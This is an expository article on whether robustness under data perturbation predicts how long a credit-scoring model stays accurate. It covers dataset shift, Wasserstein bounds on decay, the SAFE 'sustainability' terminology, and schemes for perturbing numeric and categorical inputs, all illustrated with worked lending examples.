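# Testing whether a model's predictions will last: robustness under data perturbation as a proxy

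## Robustness, sustainability and change over time: the basic ideas

Perturbation testing methods check a predictive model by deliberately changing some data (a perturbation) and measuring how much the model's predictions or errors change. If they change little, the model is robust to that perturbation. A model learns from past data, but people rely on it for months or years afterward, under conditions that nobody can sample today. Testers hope that a model that barely responds to an artificial disturbance will also stay accurate when the real data change. Some statisticians call a model's robustness to unusual or manipulated data its "sustainability", a word that suggests lasting validity and here does not refer to the environment.

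### A lender with two years to wait

Suppose a lender builds a model of loan default today and plans to use it for the next two years. The lender has records of old loans, each with inputs *x* (income, existing debt, years in the job) and an outcome *y*, which equals 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. A learning algorithm uses these records to find a rule *f* that turns inputs into a number close to the outcome. This rule is the trained model. Its output for one applicant, *f(x)*, is a prediction, here a probability of default such as 0.10.

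A loss function puts a number on how wrong one prediction is. Under squared error the loss is (*y* − *f(x)*)², so a prediction of 0.10 costs 0.01 if the borrower repays and 0.81 if the borrower defaults. The average loss over a whole population is the model's risk, a technical term unrelated to credit risk:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(y, f(x))]$$

Here *P* is the distribution of applicants and their outcomes. The lender cannot see all of *P*, so it keeps some old loans out of training and averages the loss over those. This held-out test set gives a fair estimate of the risk under *P*₀, the population that produced the old loans, but the lender needs the risk under *P*ₜ, the population *t* months from now. For a fixed model, the difference R(*P*ₜ) − R(*P*₀) is its temporal decay. A random held-out set gives no information about this decay, because the training and test loans both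 come from *P*₀.

A better check uses an out-of-time test set, which contains only loans from later months than any in training. *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the model risk group at the bank Wells Fargo, lists in-time and out-of-time sets among the ordinary ways to compare training and test performance. But an out-of-time set still lies in the past, and the wait to observe defaults makes it older. If the outcome is "defaulted within 24 months", the newest loans with a known outcome are already two years old when the model is trained.

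Lenders also face a gap between training data and applicants on the first day of use. Atif and Giudici (2026) point out in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* that credit models often learn only from accepted applicants, since nobody knows whether the rejected ones would have repaid, but lenders then use the models to score everyone who applies.

### What can change

A difference between the training data and later data is called dataset shift. Three more specific terms describe what has changed, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the model's only input is whether an applicant's debt is low or high relative to income. Today 20% of applicants have high debt. The default rate is 2% among low-debt borrowers and 10% among high-debt borrowers, and the model has learned both rates exactly.

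| | Share with high debt | Default rate, low debt | Default rate, high debt | Default rate overall | Model's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 0.034 |
| After covariate shift | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6.0% | 0.055 |
| After label shift | 21% | 4.1% | 18.8% | 7.2% | 0.065 |
| After concept drift | 20% | 2% | 20% | 5.6% | 0.050 |

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs while the relation of outcome to inputs stays the same. The lender starts to advertise to people who want to consolidate their debts, and soon half of its applicants have high debt. Every prediction is still correct. The average squared error nevertheless rises by more than 60%, simply because an event with a 10% chance is harder to call than one with a 2% chance. A rise in error is therefore not proof that a model has gone stale. (Real models have learned some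 kinds of applicant badly, and covariate shift does real damage when it brings in more of those.)

Label shift, which Prakash and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in how common the outcome is. In its usual form, the characteristics of defaulters as a group stay the same, and so do those of repayers. If a recession doubles the overall default rate, for example, Bayes' theorem implies that every applicant's odds of default rise by the same factor, here about 2.1. The model still ranks applicants correctly, but its probabilities are all too low. These low probabilities are expensive for a lender that uses them to set interest rates, but harmless for one that only approves the safest thousand applicants each month.

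Concept drift is a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. For example, if interest rates rise, the default rate among high-debt borrowers on variable rates might go from 10% to 20%. The applicants look exactly as before, so the lender can't see the change in the inputs or the model's predictions and finds out only when the defaults come in.

The categories overlap. Label shift also changes the right answer for each applicant, so it is in effect a special case of concept drift in which one factor describes the whole change. Real lending data will usually show a mixture. Prakash and colleagues regard each of these shifts as a hard problem and do not expect any model to be robust to all of them. A rise in error can also be a misleading measure of decay. In the table, a model that knew the new default rates would still have an average squared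 error of 0.063 after the label shift and 0.048 after the concept drift. Most of the increase occurs because the population has become harder to predict, which a better model could not have avoided.

### What a tester can disturb

Testers have no future data, so they perturb something they already have, most often the inputs of a fixed model. Prakash and colleagues make many slightly altered copies of each observation, run the model on every copy and compare the results with the original prediction. A perturbation budget sets the size of the change, often as a fraction of each variable's standard deviation. If applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000 euros, a budget of 2% adds random noise with a standard deviation of 400 euros, and almost every altered income lies within 1,200 euros of the true one. A model fitted to chance patterns in the training data may give these nearly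 identical applicants quite different probabilities.

The tester can instead keep the applicant's data fixed and change the sample from which the model learned. One way is to retrain on a bootstrap sample, a set of loans drawn at random with replacement from the old records until it is as large as the original sample. Another is to wait for a new batch of data and retrain on that. Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024) study the second case. They argue that existing methods optimize predictive power at each retraining without considering whether the model's structure stays similar, so they look for sequences of models that give up a little predictive power to keep the structure more stable. When the training sample is what changes, instability means that an applicant's score depends on which old loans happened to be in it.

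The remaining option is to perturb the population, by keeping the model and the individual records fixed and changing only how much each record counts. If every high-debt loan in the test set counts 2.5 times and every low-debt loan 0.625 times, the two groups have equal weight. The average squared error then rises from 0.034 to 0.055, as in the covariate shift above, although no individual prediction has changed. Weights that depend on the outcome can imitate label shift in the same way. Concept drift is much harder to imitate, because the old outcomes reflect the old relation and the tester has to guess the new one.

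### Stable predictions and stable performance

Two different quantities can stay still under a perturbation. Prediction stability is how little the outputs change, whether or not they are correct. Performance stability is how little the error against true outcomes changes. For one applicant with true outcome *y*, original prediction *ŷ* and prediction *ŷ*ₖ after the *k*-th perturbation,

$$\hat y_k - y = (\hat y_k - \hat y) + (\hat y - y)$$

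The left side is the error after perturbation. The first term on the right is how far the prediction moves, and the second is the model's error before perturbation. Prakash and colleagues use only the movement because they want to know how smooth the model is, and including its existing error would obscure that. Measuring movement also requires no outcomes, so the lender can do it for last week's applicants.

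A model's predictions can easily be stable for the wrong reason. A model that gives every applicant a 3.6% chance of default is perfectly stable under any change to its inputs, but it cannot distinguish a safe borrower from a risky one. Its average squared error today is 0.035, barely worse than the informative model's 0.034, so a lender who looked only at that number might not notice the problem. Prakash and colleagues similarly argue that a good model should respond to a large change in an important variable, and that one that does not is probably underfit. They also concede that justified sensitivity is hard to tell apart from instability, since a correct model's predictions will jump where default risk really jumps at some level of debt.

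Predictions can also change while the error barely does. Suppose retraining moves the prediction for a high-debt applicant from 10% to 12%. The applicant may well care, since the loan could now cost more. But the average squared error in that group rises only from 0.0900 to 0.0904, a change too small to detect with any realistic test set. Under concept drift, the predictions stay the same while the error grows.

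### Where "sustainability" comes from

The use of "sustainability" for this kind of property comes from Paolo Giudici and Emanuela Raffinetti, two statisticians at the University of Pavia. Their short April 2023 paper, *Sustainable, Accurate, Fair and Explainable Machine Learning Models*, proposed judging models used in finance on the four properties in its title, whose initials spell SAFE. All four measures were to come from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to describe income inequality. The paper defines sustainability as robustness "with respect to anomalous data". It gives formulas for accuracy and explainability and applies them to forecasts of bitcoin returns, but for sustainability it offers no formula or result, only the remark that a suitable score can be built from the same ingredients. Later work introduced such a score, rank graduation robustness (RGR), which measures the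 stability of a model's predictions by comparing their order before and after a perturbation.

Definitions of robustness differ in what a model must withstand. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* refers to "anomalous and cyber inflated data", while Giudici's *Statistics for a SAFE AI* refers to resilience under extreme events or cyber attacks. Each of these calls for a different test. An anomalous record might be a typing error that turns an income of 30,000 euros into 300,000. An extreme event might be the closure of a large employer, which lowers incomes across a whole town at once. An attacker looks for the smallest false statement that turns a refusal into an approval, which is a worst case rather than a random one. A model could withstand any one of these and fail under the others. None of them closely resembles two years of gradual change in who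 applies for loans and who repays them.

Later, the University of Pavia's *Secure, Accurate, Fair, Explainable Artificial Intelligence (SAFE-AI)* project page gave almost the same definition as Giudici's abstract, but with "security" in place of "sustainability". *SAFE AI*, the description of the group's software on the Python package index (PyPI), attributes the change to regulators and standard setters, who had come to separate a system's internal resilience, which they call robustness, from environmental, social and governance sustainability. *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the framework "essentially equates security with robustness".

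The replacement is far from complete. *A statistical package for safe artificial intelligence* (Babaei and Giudici, 2025) presents the same Python software but still uses "sustainability". *Sustainable artificial intelligence in finance* (Giudici and Wu, 2025) uses the word in both senses. In August 2026, *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) referred only to accuracy, explainability and robustness, but a month later *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) again used "sustainability" for the S in SAFE. Readers of this literature do best to ignore the label and look at what the authors perturbed.

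The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) find in *Lost in Vagueness* that both the definition of robustness and the methods for assessing it remain underspecified.

Time is largely absent from these definitions. Giudici and Raffinetti want their measures to monitor a model over time, but that means recomputing the scores as data arrive, not forecasting at the outset how long the model will last. The step from "robust" to "lasting" rests largely on the word "sustainability" itself. A separate scheme with a similar name, SAFE-D, comes closer to the everyday meaning of that word. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, lists sustainability and robustness as separate properties of a safe system, and suggests that sustainability may depend on watching for substantive changes in the data or in the social setting.

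One set of published results shows why the step needs checking. Giudici's slides, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, compare five neural networks that predict bitcoin prices. The network with the highest sustainability score, 0.966, had a root mean squared error of 0.105. The most accurate network had an error of 0.044 and a lower sustainability score of 0.924. A lender who chose by sustainability score alone would have picked a much less accurate network. This is weak evidence, because it covers only five models on one series and the slides do not track the errors over later periods.

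### Box's definition and the claim to test

The underlying idea is much older than SAFE. Stigler (2010) traces the statistical use of "robust" to a 1953 article by George Box on tests that compare variances. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, later defined a robust procedure more generally as one whose answers are "insensitive to departures, of a kind which occur in practice, from ideal assumptions". The qualification about practice is important. Box complained about studies that relaxed one convenient assumption, usually that errors follow a normal distribution, and kept all the others. Adding a little noise to a model's inputs while keeping everything else fixed is open to much the same complaint.

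Box also split the error in the answer into two factors. To a first approximation, it equals the size of the departure multiplied by the rate at which the departure changes the answer. Mathematics or experiment can establish the rate, because it is a property of the procedure, but the size of the departure depends on the world and can't be found by studying the procedure. Perturbation tests measure only the rate. Two default models, one that relies on income and one that relies on a credit bureau's score, could get identical robustness scores when equal noise is added to every input. If the bureau then changed its formula, only the second model's predictions would get worse.

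Using robustness as a proxy for lasting validity therefore requires an assumption about how future data will differ from today's. The models being compared must also perform about equally well now, both in average loss and in ranking applicants. Otherwise, the model that gives everyone 3.6% would always appear the most robust. The proxy claim then becomes a hypothesis that dated records can refute: among models with similar performance on today's held-out data, those whose predictions or error change least under a stated perturbation will show the least temporal decay.

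## What sensitivity to perturbation implies about future error

A mathematical argument supports the hope that a robust model will last, but only when the mix of inputs changes. If a model's expected loss varies slowly with its inputs, a modest change in who applies for loans can raise the average loss only modestly. The argument does not limit the increase in loss if applicants with the same inputs start to default more often. Interpreting a perturbation test as evidence about temporal decay therefore requires separating these two causes.

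### Splitting the change in risk

Let *r*₀(*x*) be the model's average loss today among applicants with inputs *x*, and *r*ₜ(*x*) the same average *t* months from now. Write E₀ for an average over today's applicants and Eₜ for an average over future ones. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from this split:

$$R(P_t)-R(P_0)=\underbrace{E_t[r_0(x)]-E_0[r_0(x)]}_{\text{changed inputs}}+\underbrace{E_t[r_t(x)-r_0(x)]}_{\text{changed relation}}$$

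The equation is exact because the term Eₜ[*r*₀(*x*)] appears once with each sign and cancels. Suppose the share of the lender's applicants who have high debt rises from 20% to 50%, and the default rate in that group rises from 10% to 20%. The model still predicts 10% for them, so its average squared error in that group rises from 0.09 to 0.17. The error over all applicants rises from 0.034 to 0.095. Changed inputs account for 0.021 of this 0.061 increase, and the changed relation accounts for 0.040.

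The total is the same whichever change is applied first, but the shares depend partly on the order, which is a convention. The formula changes the inputs first, so it applies the new default rate to a population that already has many high-debt applicants. In the opposite order, the changed relation accounts for only 0.016 and changed inputs for 0.045. Reversing the order can therefore reduce the share of decay attributed to concept drift from two thirds to a quarter, even though the data are the same.

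The problem is worse when new kinds of applicants appear. If the lender has never had an applicant who earns a living through delivery apps, *r*₀(*x*) is undefined for such a person, and nobody can tell whether the default rate in that group has changed. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that averages of this kind are arbitrary wherever the new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this by comparing the old and new relations only over inputs that are common in both populations, and counting the loss on rare or unseen inputs separately. In one of their examples, a model trained to predict employment from West Virginia census data is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The drop could come from a different relation between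 demographics and employment in Maryland, or from kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia, and the two causes need different remedies.

### A guarantee against changed inputs

The input part has an upper bound that depends on the Wasserstein distance *W* between today's applicants and the future population. Each way of pairing today's applicants with future ones gives an average distance between the two applicants in a pair, and *W* is the smallest such average. It is also the least average distance the data must move to turn one population into the other. If every applicant's income rises by 0.1 standard deviations and nothing else changes, *W* is 0.1.

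Now suppose that *r*₀ changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. (From here on *L* is this number, no longer the loss function.) For any pairing of a present applicant *x* with a future applicant *x′*,

$$E_t[r_0(x)]-E_0[r_0(x)]=E_{\text{pairs}}[r_0(x')-r_0(x)]\le L\cdot E_{\text{pairs}}[\text{distance}(x,x')]$$

The left side is the same for every pairing, so the best pairing gives the tightest limit:

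$$E_t[r_0(x)]-E_0[r_0(x)]\le L\cdot W$$

This is the easy half of Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, and it recurs throughout recent work on shifted data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) applies it to the expected loss of a trained model, and *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the decision of whether to replace one model with another.

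Take an invented model with an average loss of 0.30, whose owner can live with 0.40. Its expected loss changes by at most *L* = 0.5 per standard deviation of movement, and the inputs drift by 0.1 standard deviations a quarter. After one quarter the loss can have risen by at most 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and after two quarters by at most 0.10, which uses up the tolerance. The bound guarantees two quarters. In general, for a tolerated rise τ and a drift of *v* per quarter, the guaranteed time is

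$$t=\frac{\tau}{L\,v}$$

This formula is the best case for the proxy. A model with half the slope has twice the guaranteed time, if the relation between inputs and outcome stays fixed and drift is no faster than *v*. The formula doesn't imply that the model will fail in the third quarter, because quarterly movements may partly cancel and the loss may be lower at some of the input values applicants move to. When Chen and Xia simulated a logistic regression that had learned a logistic relation well, shifting the inputs had only a minor effect on its error.

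The bound is hard to improve as a worst-case statement, though. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) proves that the worst-case rise equals the radius times *L* under certain conditions, such as when the loss keeps climbing at its steepest rate far from the data. In that case, the shift can have a small average distance but move a few records very far while leaving nearly all the others in place.

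Both quantities are hard to measure. Small drifts add up across inputs. If 20 inputs each drift by 0.1 standard deviations, the population moves by 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45, and with *L* = 0.5 the guarantee shrinks from two quarters to about six weeks. Estimates of *W* from samples also run too high when there are many inputs. Chen and Xia drew pairs of samples from the same distribution, where the true distance is zero, and found that the usual estimate grew with the number of inputs. Halving this error with 20 inputs takes roughly a million times as much data. Chen and Xia correct for it by subtracting the distance between two halves of the same sample.

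*L* is the slope at a model's steepest point, and nobody can search every possible input of a complicated model to find it. Anjidani and colleagues substitute a high percentile, such as the 99th, of the slopes they find in held-out data. Their bound holds only if this substitute is at least as large as the true *L*. But about 1% of the slopes they measure exceed the 99th percentile by definition, so the condition will normally fail. The substitute may still be useful for comparisons. In one of their experiments, a score that combined this kind of slope with measures of data shift and model change had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the harm that 20 candidate updates would do. This is evidence that the score can rank updates to an image classifier, but it gives little indication of how many months any of them would last.

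### What small random noise measures

Perturbation tests rarely try to find *L*. Small random noise measures something else, as a first-order expansion shows. For a smooth model and a small change δ,

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$$

Here ∇*f(x)* lists how fast the prediction changes with each input, and its length |∇*f(x)*| is the slope in the steepest direction. If each input has independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation *b*, the prediction's root-mean-square change is about *b*|∇*f(x)*|. Averaging this over applicants, as Prakash and colleagues do in their ArPPV score, gives *b* times the model's average slope. If the noise instead follows the correlations in the data, as in their main method, directions in which the inputs usually move together count for more. The same expansion explains why training a model on noisy inputs amounts to penalizing its squared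 slope, a result that *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) credits to Bishop in 1995.

So a noise test measures slope, which is roughly what the bound requires. If the outcome stays fixed, a prediction with a gentle slope also gives a loss with a gentle slope, because the squared error of a predicted probability changes at most twice as fast as the probability itself. But the bound requires the largest slope, and the test gives only an average. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) notes that this kind of average-case sensitivity can never exceed the largest slope, and equals it for linear functions but generally not for others. A decision tree's predictions jump at thresholds, so there may be no finite *L*, however well the tree does under noise.

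Which slope matters depends on how the data may change in the future. Suppose model A's loss has a slope of 0.2 for every applicant, while model B's has a slope of 0.1 for 99% of applicants and 10.1 for the remaining 1%. Both models have an average slope of 0.2.

| Limit on the drift | Slope that bounds the rise in loss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record moves farther than ε | Average | 0.2 | 0.2 |
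| The root-mean-square move is at most ε | Root mean square | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| The average move is at most ε | Largest | 0.2 | 10.1 |

The top row follows from a lemma in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), and the middle row from a theorem in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020). Both hold only to first order, for small ε. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) adds second- and higher-order terms under stricter conditions, but the expansion is still local. The bottom row, the bound *L* · *W*, holds for shifts of any size.

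The top row supports noise tests, since the average slope is the right quantity if every record changes slightly. But lending populations often change differently. When the share of high-debt applicants rises from 20% to 50%, 70% of the records can stay the same while the other 30% jump from low debt to high. Slopes measured within a few hundred euros of today's applicants may have little to do with how the model's predictions change between low and high debt.

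The direction of movement also matters, because noise moves applicants both ways, while drift tends to move many of them the same way. If the expected loss rises linearly by 0.5 per standard deviation of debt, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves the average loss unchanged, because the increases and decreases cancel. Raising everyone's debt by 0.1 standard deviations increases the average loss by 0.05. Prediction-movement scores avoid this cancellation by squaring each movement, but squaring discards the direction. For example, a model that predicts 0.3*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂ has the same noise score whichever way the data later drifts. Its slope is 0.5 in the steepest direction, so a drift of length 0.1 in that direction changes every prediction by 0.05, but a drift of the same length that raises *x*₁ by 0.08 and lowers *x*₂ by 0.06 changes none of them.

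The gap widens with many inputs, because random noise seldom points in the direction that changes the prediction fastest. Noise of 0.1 standard deviations in each of 100 inputs moves a record a total distance of about 1, but typically changes the prediction only a tenth as much as a drift of the same length in that direction would.

### A perfectly stable model that decays

The constant model predicts 3.6% for everyone, so its slope is zero everywhere, and robustness scores that compare predictions only with other predictions can't penalize it. The formula in *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence*, for example, uses the true outcomes only to compute their average, and it would give a perfect score of 1 to a model that predicted 4% for everyone. But the constant model's error grows in both of the following futures, and it grows slightly more than the error of the model that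 distinguishes low debt from high.

| Average squared error | Today | High-debt share rises to 50% | All default rates double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative model | 0.034 | 0.055 | 0.065 |
| Constant model | 0.035 | 0.057 | 0.068 |

The middle column is consistent with the bound, even though the relation hasn't changed there and the model's slope is zero, because *L* must limit the slope of the expected loss *r*₀, which depends on the default rate as well as on the prediction. High-debt applicants default more often, so the constant model's expected loss is higher for them even though its prediction is the same. Anjidani and colleagues assume a limit on how fast the loss changes while the outcome stays fixed, and their proof applies the same limit to the expected loss. That step needs the further assumption that outcome probabilities also vary slowly with the inputs.

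Chen and Xia's bound handles this case correctly. One of its terms, the model's slope multiplied by the distance between the input distributions, is zero here. Another compares the outcomes of each present applicant with those of the future applicant in the same pair. 30% of the pairs join a low-debt applicant to a high-debt one, the two groups' default rates differ by 0.08, and the squared error differs by 0.928 between a default and a repayment. The product of these three numbers is 0.022, which equals the rise in the constant model's error. But estimating this term requires outcomes from the new population, which the lender doesn't have when it tests the model.

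### When the inputs stay put

In the right-hand column of the table, the default rate rises from 2% to 4% for low-debt borrowers and from 10% to 20% for high-debt borrowers. The mix of applicants stays at 80% low-debt and 20% high-debt, so *W* and the input part of the decay are both zero. The informative model predicts 36 defaults per thousand loans, but 72 occur.

Squared error makes it easy to see why the model's slope is no help here. If applicants with inputs *x* default with probability *p(x)*, the expected loss for them is *p(x)*(1 − 2*f(x)*) + *f(x)*². Only *p* changes over time, so

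$$r_t(x)-r_0(x)=\big(p_t(x)-p_0(x)\big)\big(1-2f(x)\big)$$

The formula contains the change in the default rate and the level of the prediction, but not the slope of *f*. For high-debt applicants, it gives 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, which is the rise from 0.09 to 0.17 in the first example above.

No test on the inputs, however clever, can put a useful limit on the relation part. Two futures could have identical applicants, with default rates staying the same in one and doubling in the other. A test that uses the model, today's records and even every future application form must give the same result for both, because all of these are the same in both. Yet the informative model's decay is zero in the first future and 0.031 in the second. The only limit such a test can give is the largest value the loss can take, which is 1 for squared error on a probability.

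Changes of this kind are common. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error, people's behavior and unrecorded factors. Chen and Xia trained a neural network to predict the transition temperatures of proteins from 60 enzyme families, then tested it on 120 other families. They attribute its failures mainly to differences in the relation between features and temperature. Because the test compared enzyme families rather than time periods, it shows only that changes in this relation can account for the larger part of a model's error.

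### What to fix before testing

The tester can bound the relation part only by assuming a limit on how far default rates will move. If no group's rate will move by more than 5 percentage points, the formula above keeps that part below 0.05. The assumption comes from knowledge of lending, perhaps from default rates in past recessions, because perturbing today's inputs can't supply it. More data won't remove the need for it. In *Distributionally Robust and Generalizable Inference*, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2023) derive a confidence interval for an average when the population may shift by up to a stated amount. One term in its width shrinks as the sample grows, while the other depends only on the size of the allowed shift. In their view, no statistical finding holds under arbitrary shifts, so it is more useful to ask which kinds of shift would invalidate it.

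Before choosing any noise, the tester therefore has to settle the horizon, the tolerated rise in loss, and which shifts count as plausible. The bound then gives a maximum for *L*. Over eight quarters, with a drift of 0.1 standard deviations a quarter and a tolerated rise of 0.1, *L* can be at most 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. The invented model's *L* of 0.5 is four times that limit. This calculation allots the whole tolerance to changed inputs. If the owner reserves 0.06 of the 0.10 for a changed relation, the same model is guaranteed to stay within the remaining 0.04 for less than one quarter.

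The list of plausible shifts also determines what the test should perturb. *Veridical Data Science* (2019) argues that the trust a result deserves depends on the justification for the perturbation, which should mimic a process that could have produced the data. Noise limited to 2% of a standard deviation might mimic rounding and small reporting errors in stated incomes. But it is only a fifth as large as the invented model's input drift in one quarter, and it doesn't move applicants in a common direction. A lender that expects a debt consolidation campaign should instead move applicants from low debt to high, and one that expects a recession has to change the outcomes as well.

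## Choosing and generating the input perturbations

After deciding which changes to guard against, the tester must make altered copies of each record in the test set. How far the predictions move depends on both the model and how the tester made the copies.

### Noise for numeric variables

The simplest scheme adds Gaussian noise to every numeric input. Prakash and colleagues, who call this raw perturbation, change variable *j* of applicant *i* in copy *k* by

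$$\Delta x_{ikj} = b\,\sigma_j\,\varepsilon_{ikj}$$

Here *b* is the budget, σ*ⱼ* is the variable's standard deviation across applicants and ε is a random draw with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying by σ*ⱼ* makes perturbations comparable across variables with different units, such as euros and years. The draws for one copy follow the correlations in the data, so inputs that usually rise together tend to rise together in the copies.

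One cardholder in the Taiwanese credit data that Prakash and colleagues use had bills of 19,549 and 19,920 New Taiwan dollars in two months. Suppose that the bills in each month have a standard deviation of 60,000 across cardholders, and that the correlation between the two months is 0.95. A 5% budget then gives noise with a standard deviation of 3,000. To make one copy, the tester draws two independent standard normal numbers, say 1.2 and −0.5. The first bill uses 1.2, and the second uses 0.95 × 1.2 + √(1 − 0.95²) × (−0.5) ≈ 0.984. Multiplying these values by 3,000 and adding the results to the original bills gives 23,149 and 22,872.

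The independent version of the scheme uses 1.2 and −0.5 directly, which gives bills of 23,149 and 18,420. These are much farther apart than the originals, but the gap is not unusual, because under the assumed figures the difference between the two bills has a standard deviation of about 19,000 across cardholders. This is why Prakash and colleagues consider it acceptable to ignore correlations when the budget is small.

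Correlations can still affect how far the predictions move. If a model adds the two bills, its predictions move about 40% farther under correlated noise, because the two changes reinforce each other. If it uses the difference between the bills, they move about 4.5 times farther under independent noise. Neither kind of noise is a stricter test for every model, so the choice should depend on the source of the change. Typing errors in two fields are probably independent, while a change in household spending would affect both bills.

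A change of 3,000 dollars is trivial for someone with a bill of 400,000 but large among cardholders who owe almost nothing. Prakash and colleagues' adaptive version therefore moves records less where the data are dense. They divide each variable into quantile bins and smooth the standard deviations of neighboring bins to get a local spread *s_q* for bin *q*. The scale σ*ⱼ* in the formula then becomes

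$$\tilde\sigma_{ij} = \frac{s_q}{\min(\max_q s_q,\ \sigma_j)}\,\sigma_j$$

For example, the local spread might be 2,000 among small bills and 90,000 among the largest. The denominator is then 60,000, which cancels σ*ⱼ* and leaves only the local spread. A 5% budget gives small bills noise of about 100 dollars and the largest about 4,500. This suits errors that grow with the amount, such as rounding to the nearest few percent. It also makes the test gentler for most records, so testers can't compare an adaptive score with a raw one.

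PiML's *Robustness*, a guide to a Python toolbox for testing models, describes another approach for skewed data. The toolbox replaces each value with its quantile, adds uniform noise to the quantile and converts the result back to a value. The guide's example has ten values: 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50. Adding noise of 0.12 to a value of 3 at quantile 0.7 gives 0.82, which is nearest to quantile 0.8, so the 3 becomes 40. Every perturbed value occurs in the original data, but a small change in quantile can cause a large change in value, and a model may be right to react to that change.

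### Range limits and whole numbers

Noise can push a value outside the range seen in the data. Prakash and colleagues clip such values to the observed minimum or maximum. This prevents impossible values, such as a negative number of years in a job, but it weakens the test for values near the limits. For the applicant with the highest income, half the copies keep the original income, which reduces the root-mean-square change in that input by about 30%. Clipping also excludes one of the most predictable changes over time, since inflation will eventually lift some incomes above the old maximum.

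For variables that take only whole numbers, Prakash and colleagues round the perturbed value, because the model's behavior at 2.4 late payments is irrelevant. But rounding cancels small noise. If the number of late payments has a standard deviation of 1, a 5% budget gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The rounded value changes only when the noise exceeds 0.5 in either direction, which is ten standard deviations. To change 10% of the copies, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 0.3, six times the nominal budget. Prakash and colleagues therefore increase the noise scale for discrete variables. Anyone who does this should report the increased scale or the share of values that changed, because the nominal 5% no longer describes the noise applied.

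### Categories

Marital status has no natural order or distance, so a small change is hard to define. One option is to redraw the category at random, in proportion to how common each category is. The PiML toolbox does this for a chosen share of records. If categories A, B and C make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the data and PiML redraws 30% of records, only about 20% of all records change category, because a redraw often returns the old one.

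Prakash and colleagues call this approach shuffling. They object that it ignores how close values are to each other, even though a change in the recorded weather from foggy to rainy is intuitively smaller than one from foggy to sunny. Shuffling several variables can also produce nonsensical records, such as an applicant listed as married whose household count includes no spouse.

Their alternative is a pseudo-distance, the difference between two categories' average outcomes. In the Taiwanese data, the default rate was 23.5% for people with a university education, 25.6% for those with a high school education and 7.7% for those in the "others" category, so university is close to high school and far from "others". They rescale each variable's distances so that the largest is 1, then add up the distances over all *p* categorical variables. Under a budget *b*, a copy may take any combination of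 categories that occurs in the training data and lies within a total distance of *b* × *p*.

Defining closeness by outcomes is odd. Married people and people with "other" marital status, which may include the divorced and separated, had default rates of 23.5% and 23.6%, so the method treats them as almost identical, although their finances may have little in common. The definition also makes a model more likely to appear robust. The method favors moves between categories with similar average default rates, and these moves barely change the predictions of a model that has learned those averages. The distances may also become outdated, since concept drift can change the default rates they are based on.

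The rescaling also turns similar differences in default rate into very different distances. Default rates differ by 2.3 percentage points between married and single people, and by 2.1 between people with university and high school education. But the rescaled distances are 0.97 and 0.12, because the education categories include "others", whose default rate is very different. Prakash and colleagues use a 20% budget for three categorical variables (sex, education and marital status), which permits a total distance of 0.6. By their formula, no copy can change an applicant's sex or move anyone between married and single, while moves between university and high school fit well within the limit. They acknowledge that their measure may miss the true closeness of two categories and that subject knowledge could supply a better one.

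### Errors that occur in the application

All these schemes derive the size of the noise from the spread of the data. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, begin instead with the errors that could reach the model in use, such as measurement noise and mistakes in data processing. For each record *x*, the tester specifies a probability distribution for the error δ. It can differ between records. A self-employed applicant's stated income may be wrong by thousands of euros, while one taken from a payroll file is nearly exact. If *f(x)* is now the decision to approve or refuse, its robustness is

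$$1 - P\big(f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\big)$$

To estimate this, the tester draws many random errors, runs the model on each altered record and counts how often the decision changes. Scher and Trügler use 10,000 draws per record in their small examples, which keeps the standard error at or below 0.005. (Their printed integral divides by the volume of the region where the decision changes, which would not give a probability. The sampling procedure omits this division.) For categorical inputs, a transition matrix gives the probability that one category replaces another. When the model predicts a number, the tester counts changes above a chosen threshold.

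Scher and Trügler suggest that an insurer could use such a calculation when a rejected customer challenges a decision, or send the least robust decisions to a human. The calculation does not depend on whether the original decision was correct, so it measures only how stable the prediction is.

The method requires knowledge of the errors, which is sometimes available. In one example, a model predicts from ten weather variables whether visibility at the airport of Graz, Austria, will be below 10 kilometers. The weather dataset includes ten alternative reconstructions of each hour, and the disagreement among them gives the size and correlations of the errors for that hour. For many of the hours tested, the prediction would almost certainly stay the same under such errors, and the probability of this never fell below 0.5.

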